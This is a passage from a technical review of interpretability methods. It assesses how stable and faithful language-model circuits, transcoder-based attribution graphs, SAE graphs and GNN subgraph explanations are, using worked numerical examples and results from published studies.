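No score changes by more than 0.02, but the circuit changes from {a, b, c} to {a, b, d}, so the Jaccard index between the two circuits is only 0.5.

### Early tests of fixed circuits

In 2024, researchers mostly tested known circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests. The circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about equally often. When the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be independent of the full model's performance. The circuit should also have no unnecessary edges, which they checked by comparing the effect of removing an edge from the circuit with the effect of removing one from a randomly added path.

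The tests covered six circuits. Two came from small models built to follow a known algorithm, and both passed all three tests. The published IOI and Greater-Than circuits for GPT-2 small failed all three, though they were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's could be removed with little loss of fidelity.

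*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that a circuit's fidelity also depends on how the analyst disables the rest of the model. The IOI circuit's discoverers replaced the outputs of whole components with averages and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the values on individual edges, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median recovery was well over 100%.

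One of the hand-built models shows why no single method is correct. The model calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x", and one of its edges carries only the character positions, which are the same for every input. The edge seems unnecessary when the input is corrupted, because its value doesn't change, but it seems essential when it is set to zero, because that removes the positions. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

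Miller and colleagues also found that fidelity varied greatly between individual texts, reaching tens of thousands of percent on some. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) later traced most such extremes to dividing by a small change in the full model's output. If corrupting the input changes the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the changes differ by only 0.2, but fidelity is 0.21/0.01, or 2,100%.

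### Rebuilding circuits from resampled data

None of these tests shows whether a different sample of texts would have produced the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) investigated this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using the three tasks above and three models: GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (about ten times as large), and the version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions.

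They drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each model and task, and built a circuit from each with EAP-IG. They also built circuits from new datasets of the same kind and, for every task except SVA, from paraphrased prompts. They measured fidelity by *circuit error*, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs. For structural stability, they used the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

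| Source of the datasets | Average circuit error | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.440 | 0.561 |
| New datasets | 0.300 | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.150 | 0.799 |

The individual results vary widely around the averages. Each cell below gives the circuit error followed by the Jaccard index. There are no results for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrased |
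|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.21 / 0.42 | 0.24 / 0.74 | 0.22 / 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-Instruct | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.18 / 0.51 | 0.17 / 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.66 / 0.39 | 0.15 / 0.86 | 0.16 / 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-Instruct | 0.69 / 0.34 | 0.22 / 0.76 | 0.18 / 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.88 | 0.01 / 0.89 |
| SVA | Llama | 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.80 | – |
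| SVA | Llama-Instruct | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.77 | – |
| SVA | GPT-2 small | 0.08 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 1.00 | – |

The average error for paraphrasing is low partly because it excludes SVA, where Llama's errors are highest. Over the five rows with all three kinds of data, the average error is 0.38 for the bootstrap, 0.16 for new datasets and 0.15 for paraphrases, and the Jaccard indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. The bootstrap results still differ clearly from the other two, but the results for new datasets and paraphrases are now similar.

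Resampling added almost nothing to the circuits' error. The Llama-Instruct circuits that Méloux and colleagues built from the original data had errors of 0.20 on Greater-Than, 0.69 on IOI and 0.75 on SVA, compared with 0.21, 0.69 and 0.75 under the bootstrap. They interpret the high bootstrap error as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data, but these results suggest a different cause.

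Bootstrap circuits also differ much more than circuits from new datasets, which is odd because average scores should vary about equally in both if the datasets are the same size. Llama's IOI error was 0.66 in one condition and 0.15 in the other, which suggests that the original dataset differed from the new ones in some other way, perhaps size or difficulty. That difference may also explain some of the apparent instability.

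Chance overlap is negligible here, though it can make dense graphs look stable. GPT-2's IOI circuit has about 20 edges, and two random sets of 20 edges would share 0.01 edges on average. An index of 0.67 means two circuits share about 16 of their 20 edges.

The index of 1.00 for GPT-2 on SVA means little, because that circuit has only one edge in most of the settings tried. This leaves IOI as the only informative comparison between GPT-2 and Llama. The Llama circuits on IOI are much less stable, as Méloux and colleagues point out, but they are also much less faithful. With around seven edges, they disagree with the model on two-thirds of the texts, so their instability is weak evidence about how Llama solves the task.

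Stability does not indicate fidelity either. Llama's SVA circuits are more stable than its Greater-Than circuits (an index of 0.66 versus 0.42), but their predictions differ from the model's almost four times as often.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is at least 0.8 over 100 or more bootstrap datasets. Only the one-edge circuit met this standard. A fixed threshold is harder for small circuits to meet. Replacing one edge out of seven lowers the index to 0.75, while replacing two out of 20 lowers it to 0.82.

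### Where the variation comes from

Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than to find out how much the scores vary before any approximation. The standard deviation of an edge's score across texts was typically about half its average. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Both were generally smaller under EAP, but the averages shrank more, so the relative variability rose.

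The variation in the exact scores isn't measurement error. An edge may simply matter more in some sentences than in others, and its average over all possible sentences is still a fixed number. How precisely an analyst can estimate that number depends on the sample size. Suppose two edges have true averages of 0.41 and 0.39, their scores vary independently, and only one of them can make the cut-off. The chance that a dataset ranks them in the wrong order is:

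| Standard deviation across texts | 100 texts | 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average (like the exact scores) | 24% | 1% |
| Equal to the average (like EAP) | 36% | 13% |

In this example, even the exact scores are fairly unstable with 100 texts, approximating them adds more instability, and the cut-off means that every reversal produces a different circuit. The study doesn't measure how much each of these contributes to the instability of complete circuits, because all its circuits come from EAP and its variants.

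Better approximations seem to help. Wu and colleagues developed a method that tracks how an edge's value changes along the path between the two inputs. Suppose the value rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays there, while the gradient is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. The true effect is 2. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change and gets 1, whereas the new method weights each gradient by the change in value at that point and gets 2. They compared circuits from four samples of 1,000 texts, one sentence pattern at a time. The new method's Jaccard indices were higher than EAP-IG's or about the same, and its fidelity was comparable.

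Leaving borderline components undecided can also make the cut-off less sensitive. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure that does this for image classifiers. Over 40 random seeds, its circuits had an average index of 0.973. The seeds changed only the procedure's random deletions from the data, so this result mainly reflects a reduction in query variability.

However, some of the variation is real. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence patterns, even within SVA. The patterns fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. An edge that scores 0.8 in one group and 0 in the other averages 0.40 over an even mixture of texts, but 0.48 if the mixture happens to be 60:40. A larger dataset would stabilise the proportions and therefore the circuit, but that circuit would be a blend that describes neither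 group. Wu and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with the high stability under paraphrasing in the table. The explanation may be that each paraphrased dataset still contained a broad mixture of sentences.

### Changing the corruption or the approximation

The analyst's choices can matter more than the data. For Llama-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of approximation, averaging and replacement values on the same texts, and measured each circuit's overlap with the median circuit of the seven. On Greater-Than, the other six circuits had overlap indices between 0.09 and 0.57, although five of them had the same circuit error, 0.20. For the base version of Llama on IOI, averaging the gradient at two points gave a circuit of 448 edges instead of 7 but reduced the error only from 0.65 to 0.59.

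The replacement values affect fidelity even when the edges are the same. Two of the seven combinations produced the same six-edge circuit for IOI. Its error was 0.69 with values from corrupted inputs but 0.82 with averages for each word position. Miller and colleagues had described this effect two years earlier.

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the inputs by adding random noise to GPT-2's numerical representation of each word. The circuits changed with the amount of noise, and the overlap between them varied most at an intermediate noise level. An edge can matter for a small disturbance but not for a large one, so a circuit explains how the model responds to a particular kind of corruption.

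### Different circuits that pass the same tests

If several circuits fit equally well, more data and better approximations would not identify a single one. Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* if even unlimited data cannot determine it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

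One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 535.8 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

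The number of circuits exaggerates the disagreement. If a circuit works perfectly and ten other edges make no difference to it, there are 1,024 perfect circuits with the same core, one for each combination of the ten edges. The competing interpretations are more troubling, because they attribute different algorithms to the same neurons. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, so the problem may be milder in a language model, whose components serve many purposes.

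Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for indirect object identification (IOI) circuits with a method that penalises edges it has already used. It found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, both circuits always scored the right name above the wrong one. Yet they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.04, which is about twice the overlap expected by chance.

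These circuits passed a weaker test than agreement with the model's full output. When Chen and colleagues used a different search method and required circuits only to favour the right answer, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an index of 0.06. When they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest index was 0.34. A stricter definition of fidelity therefore rules out many of the alternatives. A search through more than 32,000 edges may also assemble a circuit that can do the task but that the full model doesn't rely on.

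In their 2026 study, Méloux and colleagues do not treat instability as proof of non-identifiability, since sampling noise can also cause it. Stability does not prove identifiability either. As with the breast cancer trees, a circuit search with enough data will keep selecting the circuit with slightly higher scores, even if another is equally good.

### One mechanism or several

A more optimistic reading is that different edge sets are interchangeable parts of one mechanism. Two circuits could share the few edges that matter most and differ in many that can replace one another. Their Jaccard index would still be low because it weights every edge equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core.

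There is some evidence that a small set of edges recurs across circuits. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits built for GPT-2 small with several settings varied at once, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared, and a handful appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. In *CIRCUS* (2026), edges that survived all 25 versions of a pruning procedure had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one. However, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of disabling it was only 0.29, so an edge's frequency is a poor substitute for testing its effect by intervention.

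Removing edges together tests more directly whether two circuits are true alternatives. If they are, removing either should do little harm and removing both should stop the behaviour. When Chen and colleagues removed the first of their two IOI circuits, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. So the second circuit doesn't take over when the first is removed. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or the other remaining edges interfere with the second circuit.

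By intersecting many circuits, they also found a chain of just three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time on its own. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head in a late layer, and from there to the output. Removing these edges from the full model had the following effect:

| Edges removed | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
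| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

If the chain were the only route, cutting one edge would do as much damage as cutting all three. The model evidently has other routes, but they seem to depend on the two remaining edges, which looks more like one mechanism with alternative routes than like separate mechanisms. Chen and colleagues conclude the opposite, because no single edge is indispensable. As further evidence, they report that when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found working circuits for each that contained none of the three edges. That fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the circuit depends on the sentence pattern.

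Another test is to run a circuit from one dataset on texts from another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this for variants of the same task, whose circuits had average indices between 0.30 and 0.66. For some pairs, neither circuit was faithful on the other variant's texts. In a task that requires tracking which item belongs to whom, one variant's own circuit had a fidelity of 93%, but another variant's circuit had only 39% on the same texts. The two circuits were not interchangeable, although their index was 0.46.

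A successful transfer needs a control, because the shared edges may serve almost any task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits for different tasks in Google's Gemma-2 models have overlap indices from 0.62 to 1.00 when the nodes are whole components, and the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI are identical. When the nodes are single neurons, the overlap is at most 0.19 for nearly all pairs of tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures both shared edges and how well one task's circuit performs another task, which can distinguish general machinery from task-specific mechanisms.

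Even two circuits that transfer perfectly might reach the same answer by different steps, as a forest and the single tree compiled from it can. An analyst could check this by intervening inside each circuit. If both IOI circuits first identify the repeated name and then suppress it, replacing the intermediate value that represents that name with one from a sentence about other people should change both answers in the same way. If only one answer changes, the circuits are different mechanisms, even if they agree on ordinary texts.

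## Attribution graphs built on a replacement model

Attention heads and MLPs take part in many unrelated behaviours, so a circuit made of them can be hard to read even when it is stable. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes replacing the MLPs with more readable components before drawing the graph.

The replacement is a *transcoder*, a network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. It has millions of units, called *features*, but only a hundred or so are active at each word, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a *cross-layer* transcoder. Each of its features reads the model's running total at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude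 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the research model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of about 21.7%.

### The replacement model on its own

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoders gives a *replacement model*, which is a surrogate in the ordinary sense. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts. Errors build up from layer to layer because each layer's features receive slightly wrong inputs from earlier layers, which differ from the inputs they were trained on.

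The choice of prompts makes the 50% figure hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original model predicts the correct token with less than 80% confidence. This sensibly excludes trivial predictions, but it also means that the replacement model matches the original exactly when it predicts the correct token. An unrelated language model of similar ability would often match the original too, without sharing any of its workings. Prompts that the original gets wrong would be more informative, because general competence is less likely to explain why a replacement makes the same mistakes.

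### Agreement guaranteed by construction

A model that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain individual outputs very well. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its MLP inputs and outputs, its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the denominators its normalisation steps divide by.
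2. Run the transcoder on the recorded inputs.
3. At every layer and word position, subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's. The difference is the *error term*.
4. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's output plus this error term, and fix the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.

The local model now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this is no evidence that the transcoder is accurate. Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 5.0 and the transcoder gives 3.8. The error term is 1.2, and the sum is 5.0. If the transcoder had given −20, the error term would be 25 and the sum would still be 5.0. The outputs would also match if the transcoder had random weights or always output zero.

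Fixing the attention patterns and denominators makes each feature's input a sum of contributions. The resulting *attribution graph* has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. An edge's weight is the activity of its source feature multiplied by a fixed connection strength. If a "Digital" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to a "say D" feature, the edge between them has a weight of 0.8.

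In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the last three words of the name activate features for writing their initials in the right positions. These activate "say DAG" features, which make that output more likely.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later continues with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traced the answer "B" to the letter beside the right option, without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

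### Completeness and replacement scores

Since the outputs always agree, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the graph depends on error terms. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a node's *influence* is the total strength of all its paths to the output.

Here is a small invented graph with two features, A and B:

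| Receiving node | From prompt tokens | From A | From B | From error terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | – | 0.3 |
| Output | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

B has an influence of 0.6. A reaches the output directly and through B, so its influence is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

The *replacement score* is the share of the output node's input that traces back to the prompt entirely through features. All such paths go through A, so the score is 0.8 × 0.72, or about 0.58. The other 0.42 traces back to error terms.

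The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error terms, weighted by influence. The output counts with a weight of 1, so the score is

(1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.72 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.72) ≈ 0.82.

Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit. An error term feeding into B reduces B's own contribution to the average, but the replacement score excludes all influence that starts at the error term.

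For a sample prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The per-layer graph, which uses a separate transcoder for each layer, had almost the same completeness (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the difference. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. If every node took 20% of its input from error terms, about 60% of the influence would remain after 2.3 steps (0.8^2.3) and 44% after 3.7.

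A shorter path can also misdescribe the original model. For an analogy that asks for Copenhagen's country, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features at the first layer. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If the original model works as the per-layer graph describes, the cross-layer graph is less faithful despite its better score, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because one feature that writes to seven layers incurs a smaller penalty than seven similar features that write to one layer each, whatever the original model does.

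Readers usually see a pruned graph, which is less complete. For another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, but the default pruning left a graph with 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) apply the same scores to conversations, where a node for every feature at every token soon becomes unmanageable. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, they use one node per feature for each turn. They estimate that a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens needs about 5,000 nodes this way, compared with 128,000 when each token has its own nodes. Their features come from *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), which describe the running total at one layer instead of imitating an MLP.

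On 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the turn-averaged graphs had lower completeness and replacement scores than graphs built from ordinary single-token features. A nested design, which learns both kinds of feature together, scored highest. All the scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six, but Der and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Changing a feature in the original model

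Neither score shows whether the original model takes the steps in the graph. A transcoder that reproduced every MLP output exactly on ordinary text would have no error terms and score 1 on both, even if it computed those outputs differently from the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues test whether the model takes these steps by changing a feature's contribution inside the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

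For the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has one route for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the final-digit route weakened while the size route remained mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning the model would have added 6 to 6 and answered 92.

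Some of these predictions could hardly fail. The weight of an edge from A to B gives the effect of a change in A on B's input when attention is fixed, and the experimenters also held attention fixed in the original model. The real test is whether the change in B then affects C and the output as the graph implies. Effects that depend on changes in attention remain untested.

The experimenters also had a lot of freedom in the individual case studies. They usually changed several related features together, checked only the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Sometimes they had to push a feature's activation far below zero to change the output, which may put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Testing explanations by deleting parts of the input has the same problem.

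A more systematic test switched off, one at a time, every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs help find features that matter, but the correlation appears to include directly connected pairs, for which some agreement is built in.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the original and local replacement models and compared how their internal activations responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even the best possible scaling would leave 36% of the squared change unexplained at that cosine (1 − 0.8²), so most of the error came from a difference in the direction of the responses. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

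Larger transcoders agreed with the original model's next token more often but responded slightly less faithfully to perturbations. Choosing a transcoder for its predictive fidelity would therefore have favoured the ones that did slightly worse on the perturbation test.

Der and colleagues used 36,000 interventions to test the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of their conversation graphs. They added a small fixed vector in one feature's direction throughout a turn and measured the change in another feature's input. The change had the same sign as the edge nearly 100% of the time, and at least 95% in every graph. But the edge weights come from gradients of that same input, so this mainly shows that the gradients are accurate for small changes.

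The correlation between edge weights and effects was weaker for turn-averaged features than for the other two kinds. It also fell as conversations got longer, while completeness and replacement rose. The test itself may explain part of the mismatch, because an edge weight includes how active the source feature was, but the intervention pushed every feature by the same amount. The correlation could therefore be imperfect even if the gradients were exact.

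### Features that switch on or off

Attribution graphs normally include only the features that were active on the original prompt, but changing one feature can activate others. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens in sparse autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. In its main example, from the small language model Pythia-70M, 16 of 32,768 features are active at each position. A tiny increase in the score of a feature just below the cut-off can raise its activity from zero to the level of the cut-off.

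Across five public pairs of SAEs, switching off one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On the main pair, the usual graph predicted the resulting activities with a median relative error of 0.74. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. Li's alternative applies the predicted changes to every feature's score and then selects the top 16 again, which reduced the error to 0.12.

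The improved graph predicted the features' activities better than the usual one, but it was less accurate when Li used those predictions to estimate how an intervention would affect subject–verb agreement. When features switched on or off, converting them back into the model's activations produced a larger change than the one that occurred in the model.

Anthropic's transcoders use a separate threshold for each feature instead of a fixed number of active features. Their output can also jump when a feature crosses its threshold, but Li did not test that design. In a pair of SAEs whose features increase smoothly from zero, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

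### Interventions on an image model

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted the method to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into an image over several steps. They built their local replacement model in a similar way, so it also reproduces the original exactly. Each graph explains one feature at one layer and step, not a whole image, and covers only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks.

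The interventions are a stronger test because the researchers judge the final image. A change has to pass through 41 blocks that the graph doesn't model, and attention can change in response. For ten experiments, human annotators compared images made with and without an intervention, without knowing which was which. Five of the experiments had three annotators, whose pairwise kappa was between 0.71 and 0.80, and the other five had one.

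Mazur and colleagues also compared the graph with simpler ways of choosing features. In one experiment, they tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. With the same budget, changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time. This is good evidence that the graph helps find useful features, although an intervention can succeed even if some of the edges between those features are wrong.

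The examples came from an exploratory search of about 2,000 features and 150 graphs. The researchers kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. This reduces the risk that they reported only successes.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) had already warned, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, that good agreement on familiar data may not extend to unfamiliar data. They trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets, such as "([]{})", to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

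They then simplified the attention layer that finds the matching bracket. This layer compares vectors, and one method kept only the few dimensions in which those vectors varied most across the training data. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

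The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was enough for familiar sequences, but a version with eight dimensions failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

A simplified version can also make the original model look more accurate than it is. In another version, the layer attended only to the highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original well on new patterns, but on deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

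Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. The simplified versions matched the original models less well on other programming languages. The worst case was an attention head involved in repeating earlier words. With that head simplified, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap, so unfamiliar data doesn't always cause a problem. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspected that simplifying a whole circuit could have a larger effect.

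In a local replacement model, this kind of failure never appears in the output, because the error terms compensate for it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals. Almost all the graph's nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the refusal could not be traced to its source. The local model still gave exactly the same output as the original. Completeness and replacement scores can reveal that the explanation is missing in such cases.

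Training on more varied data can help. Der and colleagues found that SAEs trained only on an assistant's turns reconstructed users' turns poorly, so they trained on both for their graphs. Ameisen and colleagues also hoped that broad training data would reduce the problem, but they measured their 50% agreement on ordinary text. Testing the same replacement model on unfamiliar kinds of text would be a direct counterpart to the bracket experiment.

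### Paraphrases and retrained components

No published study appears to have measured whether these attribution graphs stay the same after paraphrasing the prompt or retraining the transcoder. The closest evidence on retraining comes from Li, who trained SAEs for two adjacent layers of Pythia-70M from several random seeds, matched their features and transferred graphs between runs. The transferred graphs lost much of their content when each run kept only its own active features, as attribution graphs normally do. The lost content was on features just below the cut-off. Small changes in score can similarly swap edges in and out of a circuit.

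The closest result on different prompts is in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which traces how a model comes to represent concepts such as toxicity. Graphs for the same concept varied from prompt to prompt, but the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature across 100 prompts. This is a weak test of stability, because if a random feature appeared in 1% of graphs, the predictive ones would be missing from at least 79%. The prompts were also different texts, not paraphrases, and the recurrence of a feature doesn't show that its edges recur.

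Individual features are likely to depend on wording. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even more specialised features. To deal with this, the researchers group similar features by hand, and two graphs with few features in common might look almost identical after grouping. A stability test would therefore need to fix the grouping rule in advance, because otherwise the stability could come from the choices of the person doing the grouping.

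Testing paraphrases should be quick once a transcoder exists. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that building a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model it studied and a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters. Fifty paraphrases would take less than two hours on the larger model. Retraining takes longer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor, so training five with different seeds would take about 1,050 hours.

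## Subgraph explanations of graph neural networks

Some target models take a graph as input, so an explanation can be a part of that graph. For example, a *graph neural network* (GNN) might predict whether a molecule is mutagenic, meaning it causes mutations in DNA. The nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. 2-nitronaphthalene has two fused carbon rings and a nitro group, which is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms. Its graph has 13 nodes and 14 edges when hydrogen atoms are left out.

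Each atom starts with a short list of numbers that encodes its element. In every layer, the network updates each atom's list by combining it with the lists of its neighbours, so after three layers the list reflects atoms up to three bonds away. A typical GNN then averages all the atoms' lists and converts the result into a probability, say 0.95, that the molecule is mutagenic.

The usual explanation is a *subgraph*, a small set of edges that supposedly drives the prediction. GNNExplainer, one of the most popular methods, gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights to preserve the graph's predicted class while pushing most of them toward 0, and the edges with the highest weights form the explanation. For 2-nitronaphthalene, a good explanation might be the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds.

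PGM-Explainer, which Vu and Thai introduced in 2020, produces a Bayesian network instead of a subgraph. It repeatedly perturbs the features of randomly chosen atoms and records which atoms it perturbed and whether the prediction changed. It then selects the atoms most closely related to the changes and learns the network from these records. The network can show how atoms act together. In a molecule with two nitro groups, perturbing one group might change the prediction in 5% of trials and perturbing both in 90%, whereas a subgraph could only list the two groups. Because the method picks atoms at random, no unrecorded common cause can link an atom to the prediction, the way income linked postcode and score in the loan example. A new set of perturbations can still produce a different network.

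### Two removal tests

Researchers usually test a subgraph by deleting edges and running the GNN again. If f is the probability of the class in question, the two standard measures are

Fid+ = f(whole graph) − f(graph without the explanation)

Fid− = f(whole graph) − f(explanation alone).

A good explanation should have a high Fid+, because the prediction needs it, and a low Fid−, because it is enough to produce the prediction. Some researchers subtract Fid− from Fid+ to get a single score. Here are invented figures for 2-nitronaphthalene, with f = 0.95 for the whole molecule:

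| Explanation | f without it | f with it alone | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Two bonds in a carbon ring | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

Both measures favour the nitro group, but they have limits even when the GNN's outputs are sensible. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, Fid+ is close to zero for each. Neither measure penalises size, so the whole molecule always scores perfectly, and comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar size.

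The more serious problem is that deletion can produce off-distribution inputs. Deleting the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds leaves two oxygen atoms attached to nothing, and keeping only those bonds leaves 2 edges instead of 14. The GNN was not trained on graphs like these, so its output may change because the input is unusual and not because the deleted part mattered. If cutting two ring bonds lowered f to 0.35, their Fid+ would be 0.60, even if the ring had no effect on the GNN's output for any intact molecule.

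Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give a real example from MUTAG, a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled as mutagenic or not. For one molecule, they compared the correct explanation with a deliberately wrong one:

| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | Randomised Fid+ | Randomised Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.092 | 0.303 |
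| Wrong | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.056 | 0.352 |

Both standard measures rank the wrong explanation above the correct one. On its own, the correct subgraph lowers the probability by 0.627, while the wrong one slightly raises it. The remedy proposed by Zheng and colleagues, shown in the last two columns, ranks the explanations correctly.

### Deleting edges at random

Zheng and colleagues remedy this by deleting fewer edges. Their randomised Fid+ deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁ instead of deleting them all. Their randomised Fid− keeps the whole explanation, and keeps each of the other edges with probability α₂. They average the results over 50 random draws. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the standard measures. With α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the graph never changes, so both measures are zero for every explanation. The defaults, α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, keep the graphs close to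 the originals.

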